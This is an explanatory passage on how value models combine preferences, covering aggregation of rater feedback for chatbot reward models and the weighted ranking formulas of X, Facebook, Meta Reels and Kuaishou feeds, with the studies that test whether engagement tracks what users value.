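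Suppose 51 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 51 to 49 and beats C by the same margin. B beats C by 100 to 0. Across the three pairs, B wins 149 votes, A 102 and C 49. The fitted scores are about 0.7 for B, 0 for A and −0.8 for C, so the model predicts that 67% of people prefer B to A, although 51% prefer A.

If C had never been in the data, A would have come first. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the engineers included. B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 49 people rank A last. But the model ranks B first only because the data include C, and a different third answer could have put A first.

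Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for poorer students. Pooled feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while a few lose information that determines whether they can afford college. The data doesn't record family income, so it doesn't show that the two groups disagree.

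#### Keeping the disagreement

Annotators often disagree about which of two answers is better. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, examined a dataset in which several annotators judged each pair of answers. On 46% of pairs, annotators took opposite sides about which answer was better overall. They agreed far more about harm, with fully consistent judgments in 87% of cases.

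Engineers can train a value model on the share of votes for each answer instead of only on which answer won, so that a 70–30 vote becomes a target of 70%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares the two approaches, along with models that predict both an average score and a spread for each answer. The spread is needed because a target of 51% could mean either that people disagree strongly or that most have little preference.

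Wang and colleagues' model draws 32 possible scores for each answer, and the distribution of these scores can take any shape, including several separate peaks. The scores formed separate clusters for 63% of answers that people had rated both high and low, compared with 38% of answers on which people roughly agreed.

Marking down answers with widely spread scores improved accuracy in choosing the better answer by less than 0.4 percentage points. Setting aside the 30% of cases with the greatest uncertainty raised accuracy on the rest by 5 to 7 points in one benchmark. The spread of scores therefore seems most useful for deciding when to ask a person.

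#### Letting people build their own models

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food and decides which charity gets each donation. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues had donors, volunteers, charities and the nonprofit's staff each build their own value model. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, described by attributes such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. A program fitted a model to each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules and then choose whichever of the two models represented them better.

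For each donation, every model ranks the charities, and the system combines the rankings by Borda count. Participants also discussed how much say each group should have, and gave the staff the most. When the researchers applied the system to past donations, it sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without longer trips.

WeBuildAI and an ordinary reward model can thus use the same voting rule. In Pittsburgh, however, the designers chose the rule openly, each person could inspect and reject their own model, and nobody gained influence by answering more questions. The process took several sessions with each participant, which would be hard to repeat for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

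#### Would a better voting rule help?

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that AI developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In the field's best-known result, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet a few modest conditions at once. The Borda count violates the condition that the order of A and B must not depend on what people think of C. Lambert notes that a standard way around such theorems is to assume that one person's gains and losses can be compared with another's. Comparisons of answers don't provide the information needed to do this.

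In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how much average satisfaction a training method can lose in the worst case, assuming that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own scores. Ordinary training on a pooled reward model can do extremely badly, depending on which pairs people compare. Nash learning does much better. It searches for a policy that no other policy would beat in a head-to-head vote, and it has no reward model of the usual kind.

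Worst cases may be rare. Replying to such criticisms in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed that a pooled reward model ranks answers as majorities would under conditions they consider common in practice. They also showed that a small change to the loss guarantees this ranking in general.

The two papers use different standards to judge pooled models. If 51 people slightly prefer A and 49 strongly prefer B, a method that follows the majority chooses A, while one that maximizes average satisfaction chooses B. Fitting the model better cannot settle which standard a chatbot should follow.

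Others think combining preferences is the wrong goal. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, as a doctor or a librarian does, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. The college chatbot would then mention the Pell Grant because a good adviser tells students about aid, regardless of how people voted. Developers would still need a way to score how well an answer meets the standards, and the people negotiating would still need a way to settle disagreements.

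## How do social media feeds use a value model to rank posts?

Outsiders rarely see the weights in a feed's value model. X, formerly Twitter, published its weights on August 13, 2026, along with much of the software behind its For You feed. That feed mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from accounts they don't follow.

### From a few thousand posts to 35

When someone opens the feed on X, a system called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the viewer follows, and one called Phoenix searches everything else (X, May 2026). Phoenix represents the viewer and each post as lists of numbers, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the viewer's. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts from accounts the viewer has blocked.

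A second part of Phoenix makes the predictions. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from the language model Grok. It uses the viewer's past likes, shares and replies to estimate how likely they are to like each remaining post, reply to it, report it, follow its author, and so on. The May documentation lists 15 such actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions.

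X still uses an engineer-tuned weighted sum to combine its network's predictions. X says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, so the network learns for itself which posts suit a viewer, but this is true only of the predictions. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale had assumed that the weighted sum was gone, then found it in the May code, with 22 weighted actions.

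The software keeps the 50 posts with the highest scores. The feed shows only 35, so the other 15 allow for posts that safety checks remove. The software inserts ads last and may move posts to keep unsuitable ones away from the ads.

The software also stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes. A viewer who refreshes within that time may get a feed made from the same scores. X can reuse these scores because its network calculates each post's score independently of the other candidates.

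### The weights

X multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results, as Instagram does for Explore. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists the main weights. Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, gives the same figures in a fuller table:

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
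|---|---|
| Sharing the post by copying its link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending it in a direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing it in the standard way | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening a link in it | 0.2 |
| Enlarging a photo or opening a video | 0.05 each |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second |
| Visiting the author's profile | 0 |
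| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Suppose Phoenix gives a viewer a 0.04 chance of liking a post, a 0.005 chance of replying and a 0.0001 chance of reporting it. If we ignore the other actions, the score is

0.04 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 5 − 0.0001 × 234 = 0.02 + 0.025 − 0.0234 = 0.0216

If the chance of a report doubles to 0.0002, the last term becomes −0.0468 and the score falls to −0.0018. The post then ranks below every post with a positive score, even though only 2 in 10,000 such viewers would report it.

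Viewing time is the only item in the table that isn't a probability, so its tiny weight is misleading. If the formula uses the prediction in seconds, ten expected seconds of viewing add 0.04, twice as much as the chance of a like adds in this example, though the software may rescale the prediction first. Viewing time may soon count for more. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), Musk said in October that X was developing models to better predict how long people view a post and whether they read to the end. X has not explained how much these predictions will count.

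### Does one report cancel 468 likes?

Soon after the release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The claim spread so widely that X's developers added a correction to the code the next day.

Each weight multiplies the chance that one particular viewer will do something, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. That chance is usually far smaller for a report than for a like. Antipov reports that, by X's account, it is on average more than a thousand times smaller. If it is exactly a thousand times smaller, a post with a 0.04 chance of a like has a 0.00004 chance of a report. The like term then adds 0.02 to the post's score, and the report term subtracts 0.0094, less than half as much. If reports had a weight as small as that of likes, they would have almost no effect on the ranking.

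The ratio of 468 is meaningful only for probabilities. If a viewer's chance of reporting a post rises by 0.01 percentage points, the chance of a like has to rise by 4.68 percentage points to offset it.

Past reports still matter indirectly, because Phoenix learns from what people did. According to Antipov's description of X's code comments, a negative reaction mainly affects what the system recommends to people who behave similarly. It also counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. A group that opens a post from a chat to report it should therefore have little effect on the score, though mass reports could influence moderation systems outside the formula.

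As with Ana's flats, a weight alone doesn't show how much an attribute matters. According to X's comment, the weights reflect both how much the company values an action and how often people do it, so the weight of 20 doesn't mean that X values a copied link forty times as much as a like. If the typical chance of a like is 0.04 and that of a copied link is 0.0005, the like adds 0.02 to the score and the copied link only 0.01.

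### Adjustments before and after the sum

Before adding up the terms, X raises the weight on a reply to an original post from 5 to 20 if the viewer and the author follow each other. With the three chances in the example, this raises the score from 0.0216 to 0.0966. The increase is proportional to the chance that the viewer will reply, so a friend's post with no chance of a reply gains nothing.

Five more adjustments follow the sum:

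- *Negative totals.* The software squeezes all negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, in the same order, and keeps them below every other post. *Scoring and ranking*, a guide to an earlier version of the code, shows one way to do this: add a fixed amount to totals of zero or more, and rescale the negative ones to fit beneath it.
- *New authors.* The software can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around position 15 or 16.
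- *Repeated authors.* An author's best post keeps its full score. The next keeps 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%, and the share never falls below 25%.
- *Strangers.* Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow.
- *Variety.* Among roughly the top 150 posts, the software picks a set that balances high scores against similarity between posts. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the balance, with 1 meaning that only the score counts. X has it at 0.65.

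The first step, the squeeze, matters because a later step multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. Without the squeeze, this discount would bring negative scores closer to zero and move the worst of those posts up the ranking.

If the post in the example comes from a stranger who already has a higher-scoring post among the candidates, its score falls from 0.0216 to about 0.010 (ignoring any fixed amount added in the first step). The weighted sum scores each post on its own, so it can't account for an eighth post by the same person being less welcome than the first. X handles this with multipliers, and Instagram with a rule against consecutive posts by one author.

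Deciding whether a post may appear at all is separate from ranking it. X's safety rules are stricter for posts from strangers, and 26 of the checks don't apply when the viewer follows the author. Some of the spam detectors are designed to catch as much spam as possible, so they also flag some harmless posts. Hiding a harmless post matters more to the author's followers, who chose to see the author's posts, than to people who never asked for it. Other rules don't depend on the viewer's likely reaction, such as a filter that removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian law during the country's 2026 elections.

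### How much outsiders can check

Published code may differ from what a company runs. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the version that X released in 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They traced each decision in the finished timeline back through the code, ignoring code that the live system no longer reaches. They could trace no further in 13 places, where the software depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. Even published numbers can be uncertain. For example, the code for the 25% discount on strangers' posts contained a default value that X could override in its live system.

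Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes the computer scientist John Thickstun, who called an earlier 2026 release "redacted" and worried that it gave only a pretense of transparency. The August release addresses part of this criticism by including the weights, the safety filters and the code that trains Phoenix. X also began testing a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their posts' visibility in the past month.

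*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, describes a change from early December aimed at posts that fish for replies. X's software labels such posts, and according to X's description, a labeled post gets no credit for the replies it is likely to draw. Similar labels exist for posts that fish for shares and clicks. The public code lacks the final switch that would turn the change on, so Mick could only infer that it was active.

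### Weights change

Mick reports that between August and early December, the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, and the penalty for "not interested" grew in four steps from 43.2 to 55.72. The first two steps were increases of exactly 10%, and the last was one of 5%, which looks more like cautious adjustment than a new calculation of how much harm annoyance does.

The penalty for "not interested" rose by 29%, but the weight on likes rose by more. In August, a 1% chance of "not interested" canceled an 86% chance of a like. By December, it canceled only a 79% chance. The penalty therefore shrank relative to a like, though it grew relative to a copied link, whose weight is still 20. In the earlier example, changing only the weight on likes to its December value raises the score from 0.0216 to about 0.030. The post's score would then stay positive even if the chance of a report doubled.

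In Twitter's first release, in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a repost had 1, the same as in August 2026, but a reply had 13.5. A reply that the post's author responded to had a weight of 75, 150 times that of a like. A report had −369, and milder negative reactions, such as muting the author, shared a single term weighted −74. According to Twitter's documentation, engineers originally set the weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score, and later adjusted them to improve the company's metrics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that Twitter updated the published file soon after releasing it.

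Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, argue that changing the weights does not solve a deeper problem, which is that in any weighted sum, enough likes can make up for a lack of replies. They classify likes and reposts as instant reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. Among posts with the same total engagement in their data from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33% of engagement for posts linking to unreliable sources and 46% for posts linking to reliable ones. A score that lets likes make up for missing replies therefore favors the unreliable sources.

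The researchers rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and simulated how posts would spread under different formulas. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. A rule that scales down a post's score when its predicted replies and quotes are below a threshold reduced the advantage without lowering total engagement. Low predicted replies and quotes act as a partial veto under this rule, as bad brakes do when scoring a car. The result depends on the simulation and on the assumption that people who reply have thought about what they read.

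#### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's experience casts doubt on that assumption. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from internal documents, how the company had turned this into points:

| Interaction | Points in 2018 |
|---|---|
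| Like | 1 |
| Reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on how close the two people were. Giving long comments more points than likes was reasonable, because they take more effort and often mean more, but people also write them when they are furious. The company's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism, which drew the comments and shares that the new formula rewarded.

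Facebook revised the formula piece by piece. In 2020, it stopped boosting posts about politics and health for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares. That September, it cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero and made a "love" or "sad" reaction worth two likes. According to a Washington Post report on the internal documents, company data scientists had found in 2019 that posts drawing many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Research had also shown that people disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. After the cut, users saw less misinformation and were as active as before. In 2021, Facebook said it would put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

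The weight on anger seems to have been a mistake, since removing it did not worsen any of Facebook's metrics. Other changes would have involved a trade-off. The Journal reported that when staff proposed extending the change on reshares beyond politics and health, Zuckerberg was unwilling if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook had created that measure to represent what it wanted, and was by then using it to decide which fixes were acceptable.

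### How engineers tune the weights

Few engineers would claim to know whether a reply should have a weight of 5 or 13.5, so they usually pick a *goal metric*, such as the number of days people use the app, and look for weights that improve it.

The most direct way to test a weight is a live experiment. The company gives a random group of users a feed with the new weight, leaves another group's feed unchanged, and compares the two groups after a week or more. Random assignment makes it likely that any large difference came from the weight. But effects of a fraction of a percent are common, so each test needs many users. There are also many combinations to test, since fifteen weights with three candidate values each allow more than 14 million.

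*Bayesian optimization* reduces the number of tests by using the results so far to choose the next one. Suppose engineers try weights of 2, 5, 10 and 20 on replies, and the goal metric changes by −0.1%, 0, +0.2% and −0.3%. A program fits a curve through these points, with a margin of uncertainty that is narrow near the tested weights and wide in the gaps. The curve might peak near 9, while its estimate at 14 is lower but less certain. The program proposes the weights where a large improvement is most likely, the engineers test those, and the program updates the curve. To tune several weights at once, the program fits a surface instead of a curve, and the method works the same way.

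Engineers can also set guardrails, which limit how far other metrics may worsen. Without them, the search might find weights that increase use of the app but double the number of reports. In a 2019 paper, Benjamin Letham and colleagues at Facebook described a version of the search for cases where measurements of both the goal and the guardrails are noisy, and used it to tune one of the company's ranking systems.

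According to Meta's account of Instagram Explore, searching for better weights with live experiments can take more than a month when there are many weights or the goal metric responds weakly. The alternative is *offline tuning*, in which engineers re-rank the posts from past visits with new weights and measure, for example, how many of the posts people liked would have moved up. They use earlier experiments to estimate how much an improvement on past records would improve results in live use. This lets them try a new set of weights in hours instead of weeks.

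Offline tuning works only if results on old records predict live results, and often they don't. The records show how people reacted to posts they saw under the old weights. If new weights would bring up posts that hardly anyone saw before, the records contain little about how people would respond to them. Engineers therefore use offline tuning to choose a few promising sets of weights, then confirm them in a live test.

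### Learning the combination

Tuning usually produces one set of weights for all users, or one for each of a few large groups. At Pinterest, a network sets the weights for each request. Online shops use similar methods. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which a software agent picks a strategy for reordering products from a catalogue and can raise or lower the weights in fixed steps. In the newest strategy, the default weights on clicks, purchases and sales value are zero, so products keep their score from the previous ranking stage unless the agent changes something.

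Kuaishou replaces the formula with a network called EMER. Because EMER scores all the candidates together, it can learn that a fourth cooking video is worth less when three others are in the list, whereas X needs multipliers to prevent repetition. But a video's score is valid only for that list, so Kuaishou can't store it and reuse it with other candidates, as X does.

Besides the 1.39% rise in time spent in the app, the EMER team reported a rise of about 0.2% in the number of days a week people used it. The second increase is smaller but arguably better evidence of value, because people who can't find what they want may stay longer in one session but have less reason to come back the next day. The live test compared the complete system with the old formula, so neither figure shows which part of EMER produced the gain.

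Engineers can also train a system directly on whether people come back. This is hard because someone may watch a hundred videos before their next visit, and the records don't show which of those videos brought them back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023), by Qingpeng Cai and colleagues at Kuaishou, applies reinforcement learning to this problem. Each time a user requests more videos, a policy uses the user's profile and recent behavior to choose the weights for the ranking formula. The policy learns to minimize the time between visits. A critic, which here predicts how long future gaps between visits will be, lets the policy learn from each request before those gaps are known. Kuaishou deployed the system after live tests showed that it improved retention.

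Training on return visits can still confuse correlation with causation. People who use an app every day may watch more football than others, but they would come back whatever they saw. A system trained only on correlations in old records could end up showing football to everyone, even if football doesn't bring people back. Pinterest reduced this risk by first assigning weights at random, so that differences between groups of requests reflected the weights rather than the kinds of people who received them.

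Weights set by hand, which ReAlign keeps, still have an advantage when a company's priorities change, because a network that has learned the whole scoring formula may need new training data.

### Adding a survey to the formula

The attributes so far are all things people do in the app. In January 2026, Meta's engineers described how they had added survey answers to the formula for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Between videos, Meta asks some users to rate how well the one they just saw matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It then adjusts the answers because some kinds of people are more likely to see the question or respond to it.

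Meta has users' answers for only a tiny fraction of views, so it trained a small model to predict the answer for the rest. The model uses the main ranking system's predictions, along with other information about the user and the video, to estimate the chance that the user would say the video matches their interests. This estimate becomes another term in the value model and moves some videos up the ranking and others down.

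Meta had previously used rules to infer people's interests from behavior such as likes and watch time. When those rules labeled a video as a true interest, users agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the survey-trained model. In a live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

The better ratings were partly to be expected, because Meta measured success with the same survey it used for training. The rise in engagement is more surprising. If the old formula had already made the best use of clicks and watch time, adding a term for something else should have reduced engagement. The survey apparently picked up interests that the existing predictions had missed. If Meta gave the new term more weight, it could eventually have to choose between videos that people say match their interests and videos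 they watch for longer.

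## Do engagement-based scores track what users value?

Meta's survey answers are evidence of *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want, while its records of watch time are evidence of *revealed preferences*, which are what people's behavior suggests they want. Engagement-based scores, which rank posts by predicted behavior such as likes, replies and viewing time, rely mostly on revealed preferences.

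Suppose Leo says he wants long political analysis but spends his evenings on celebrity gossip. A feed that learns from his behavior will show him gossip. If gossip is a temptation he would like to resist, the feed is making his life worse. But he may have said "political analysis" because it sounds respectable, and gossip may be what he needs after work. Both his answer and his clicks can be poor guides to what is good for him, even when they match. For example, he might ask for crash diets, click on them and harm his health.

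Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that people's answers may not predict their behavior, and that the way a researcher asks can influence those answers.

### Actual and ideal preferences

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues built two news recommenders. One predicted how much a person would actually want to read an article, and was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. The other predicted how much the person would ideally want to read it, and was more likely to suggest personal finance tips.

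The researchers tested the recommenders on 6,488 people, some of whom got a random article instead. Everyone had to read the recommended article in the end, even if they had turned it down. For 2,504 people, the two recommenders would have picked different articles, which allows a direct comparison:

| | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
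| Enjoyed it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Which recommender is better depends on whether enjoyment or feeling better off matters more. Both beat a random article on every measure, so what people actually want to read is still useful evidence of value. The experiment covered one article per person. It didn't check whether anyone's finances improved, so "better off" is also self-reported.

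### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users. One held the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown first, and the other held the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

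| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The algorithm's picks did slightly better than the newest tweets overall, but that is an easy standard to beat because sorting by time uses only a tweet's age. For political tweets, the algorithm's picks did worse than the newest tweets. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed.

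The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per user. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more like it, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore create an echo chamber, in which people rarely see views they oppose.

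The trade-off may be avoidable. In another version, the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets less hostile to the out-group, instead of at random. This greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. Both results come from a very small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected. With a larger pool, users might have picked polite tweets from their opponents.

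The audit measured immediate reactions, so it can't show whether the feed changes people in the long run. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political polarization, but the effects may be different on X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (beSpacific, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave US users an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions, but according to Nature Asia (2026), switching away from it had little effect on opinions. If a feed can change what people think, it can also change what they later say they want, so stated preferences are not a fully independent check on the feed.

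### Users' values and X's feed

Asking users about single posts shows what they want to see, but not whether the feed fits their broader values. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined that fit for 715 US users of X in the fall of 2024. Participants answered questions about 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz’s list, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model rated how strongly each post in their feeds expressed each value.

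The researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed, among posts from accounts that participants followed. They compared these estimates with each participant's own ranking of the values, using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the values that the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15, which means it tended to pick the posts that fitted people's values less well. It promoted posts expressing tradition, social order and obedience to rules, and demoted posts about caring for others or protecting nature.

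To find out why, the researchers looked at what people did with posts:

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. In 2023, Twitter's formula weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues therefore suggest a feedback loop, in which users reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm learns to show them more such posts, and they reply again.

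This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by changing the weight on replies. The evidence on replies is also thin. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be only about 65 of the 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. In a repeat of the main study, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans (0.04) but still negative for Democrats (−0.20).

The −0.15 is also hard to interpret because someone can care deeply about nature but open X for football news. A feed that shows this person few posts about nature doesn't match their values, but it may be the feed they want.

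Comments by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, offer some support for the feedback loop. In a reply reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry, and that the company had known this. X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. (The code X published that month raises the weight by 15 points, from 5 to 20, which is a fourfold increase.) Bier gave no data, so outsiders can't check the size of the effect.

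### Feeds ranked by chosen values

If people's feeds don't match their values, one remedy is to let users set the weights. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a value model that does this for the same 19 values. A language model rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the post's score is the weighted sum of the ratings.

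Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement a weight of −0.5 and everything else a weight of 0. A post about a neighbor's award for volunteering, rated 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, scores 5 − 1 = 4. A post boasting about a promotion, rated 0 for caring and 6 for achievement, scores −3 and ranks below the first.

In the first experiment, 141 people saw two unlabeled versions of their own feed side by side. One was in X's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value the person held strongly. Participants picked out the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 89.7% for caring, for example, but 47.1% for avoiding upsetting others, the lowest of the 19 values.

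In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. The weighted sum can handle 19 values at once, but people find it harder to recognize the effect of their settings when they change more than one.

Among participants who could use all 19 sliders, the order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. That conclusion is too strong, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero. The experiments show that people can recognize the feeds they asked for, but the researchers didn't measure whether people liked these feeds better or felt better after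 using them. The feeds also contained only posts that X had already selected.

Personal values are only a rough guide to what people want in a feed. On average, the weights people chose with the sliders had a correlation of 0.39 with their answers to the values questionnaire.

Epstein told 404 Media that feeds in which everything matches a person's values would be "a very scary and dark reality". He suspects many people would ask for variety if they thought about it, but says he has no data on this.

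### Asking whether people will come back

One stated preference of interest to companies is whether users intend to return. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a survey that researchers at Meta built to measure this. After a video, the app asked some users how likely they were to return to the app for similar posts. The team collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries.

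A model that used people's past behavior and other data predicted with 78% accuracy whether they would watch videos the next day. Adding their answers to one survey question raised this to 83%. Adding their answers to two other questions, on whether the video was worth their time and whether it matched their interests, hardly helped.

As with Meta's survey on interests, the team corrected for uneven response rates and trained a model to predict the missing answers. Videos with a predicted chance of a positive answer above 0.76 got a fixed bonus in the ranking. Those below 0.38 got a penalty that grew as the chance fell, and the rest kept their scores. In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reports of content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

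The drop in complaints is good evidence that the survey helped the system avoid videos people dislike. But the survey question is about returning, and people also return to things they wish they could give up. A company that chooses its survey question by how well the answers predict whether users return will prefer this one to "Was this video worth your time?", although the latter is closer to what users value. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a two-week test doesn't establish long-term value for users.

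### How much weight should a behavior get?

Even a designer who wants only to serve users shouldn't always give the most weight to the behavior that is the best evidence of what they value. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) show why in *Choosing the Right Weights*, using a model with one user and two producers whose items compete for the top place. On reflection, the user would value one item more than the other. The system predicts several behaviors for each item and ranks the items by a weighted sum of those predictions.

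Each behavior has three properties:

- *Value-faithfulness* is how much higher the predicted behavior is, on average, for the better item than for the worse one. People click on good and bad items alike, so a click has less of it than a like.
- *Variance* is how noisy the prediction is. It tends to be high for rare behaviors, because the system has few examples to learn from.
- *Strategy-robustness* is how costly it is for producers to push the behavior up without improving the item, for example with a misleading title.

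If the errors in the predictions are independent, the best weight for the user on each prediction is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by its variance. Suppose a predicted survey answer has a value-faithfulness of 3 and a variance of 9, while a predicted like has a value-faithfulness of 2 and a variance of 1. The best weights are then 3/9 for the survey and 2/1 for the like, so the like should count six times as much, even though the survey is more faithful. These weights put the better item first 94% of the time, compared with 84% for weights based on value-faithfulness alone (3 and 2) and 92% for using only the like.

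A reasonable argument for using engagement is that platforms collect billions of likes but few survey answers, so a prediction of the survey answer may be too noisy to be given much weight. That is also a reason to collect more answers. If doing so cut the survey's variance from 9 to 1, the survey should count one and a half times as much as the like.

In the model, the best weights for users don't depend on strategy-robustness, meaning how hard each behavior is to game. Both producers find gaming equally hard and put the same effort into it, so their efforts cancel out and the ranking stays the same. The effort still leaves the producers worse off, so weights chosen for their benefit would favor behaviors that are hard to game. The result for users assumes that gaming doesn't change the quality of the items. On Facebook, publishers and political parties responded to the 2018 weights by posting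 angrier material, which can hurt users even if the ranking stays the same.

The researchers tested the formula on 2017 data about links shared on Facebook, drawn from a set of about 70 million links. They assumed that a "love" reaction means the user valued the link, much as the Twitter study used "See less often" as its anchor. They then measured the value-faithfulness of other reactions by their correlation with "love", and used the weights from one month to rank the next month's links. By this definition, the formula's weights produced more value than either Facebook's own weights or weights that ignored noise. They also favored links with less misinformation and from better sources, which is more convincing because neither was part of the definition. No users saw the new rankings, so the test can't show how people or publishers would have reacted.

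### Why platforms keep using engagement

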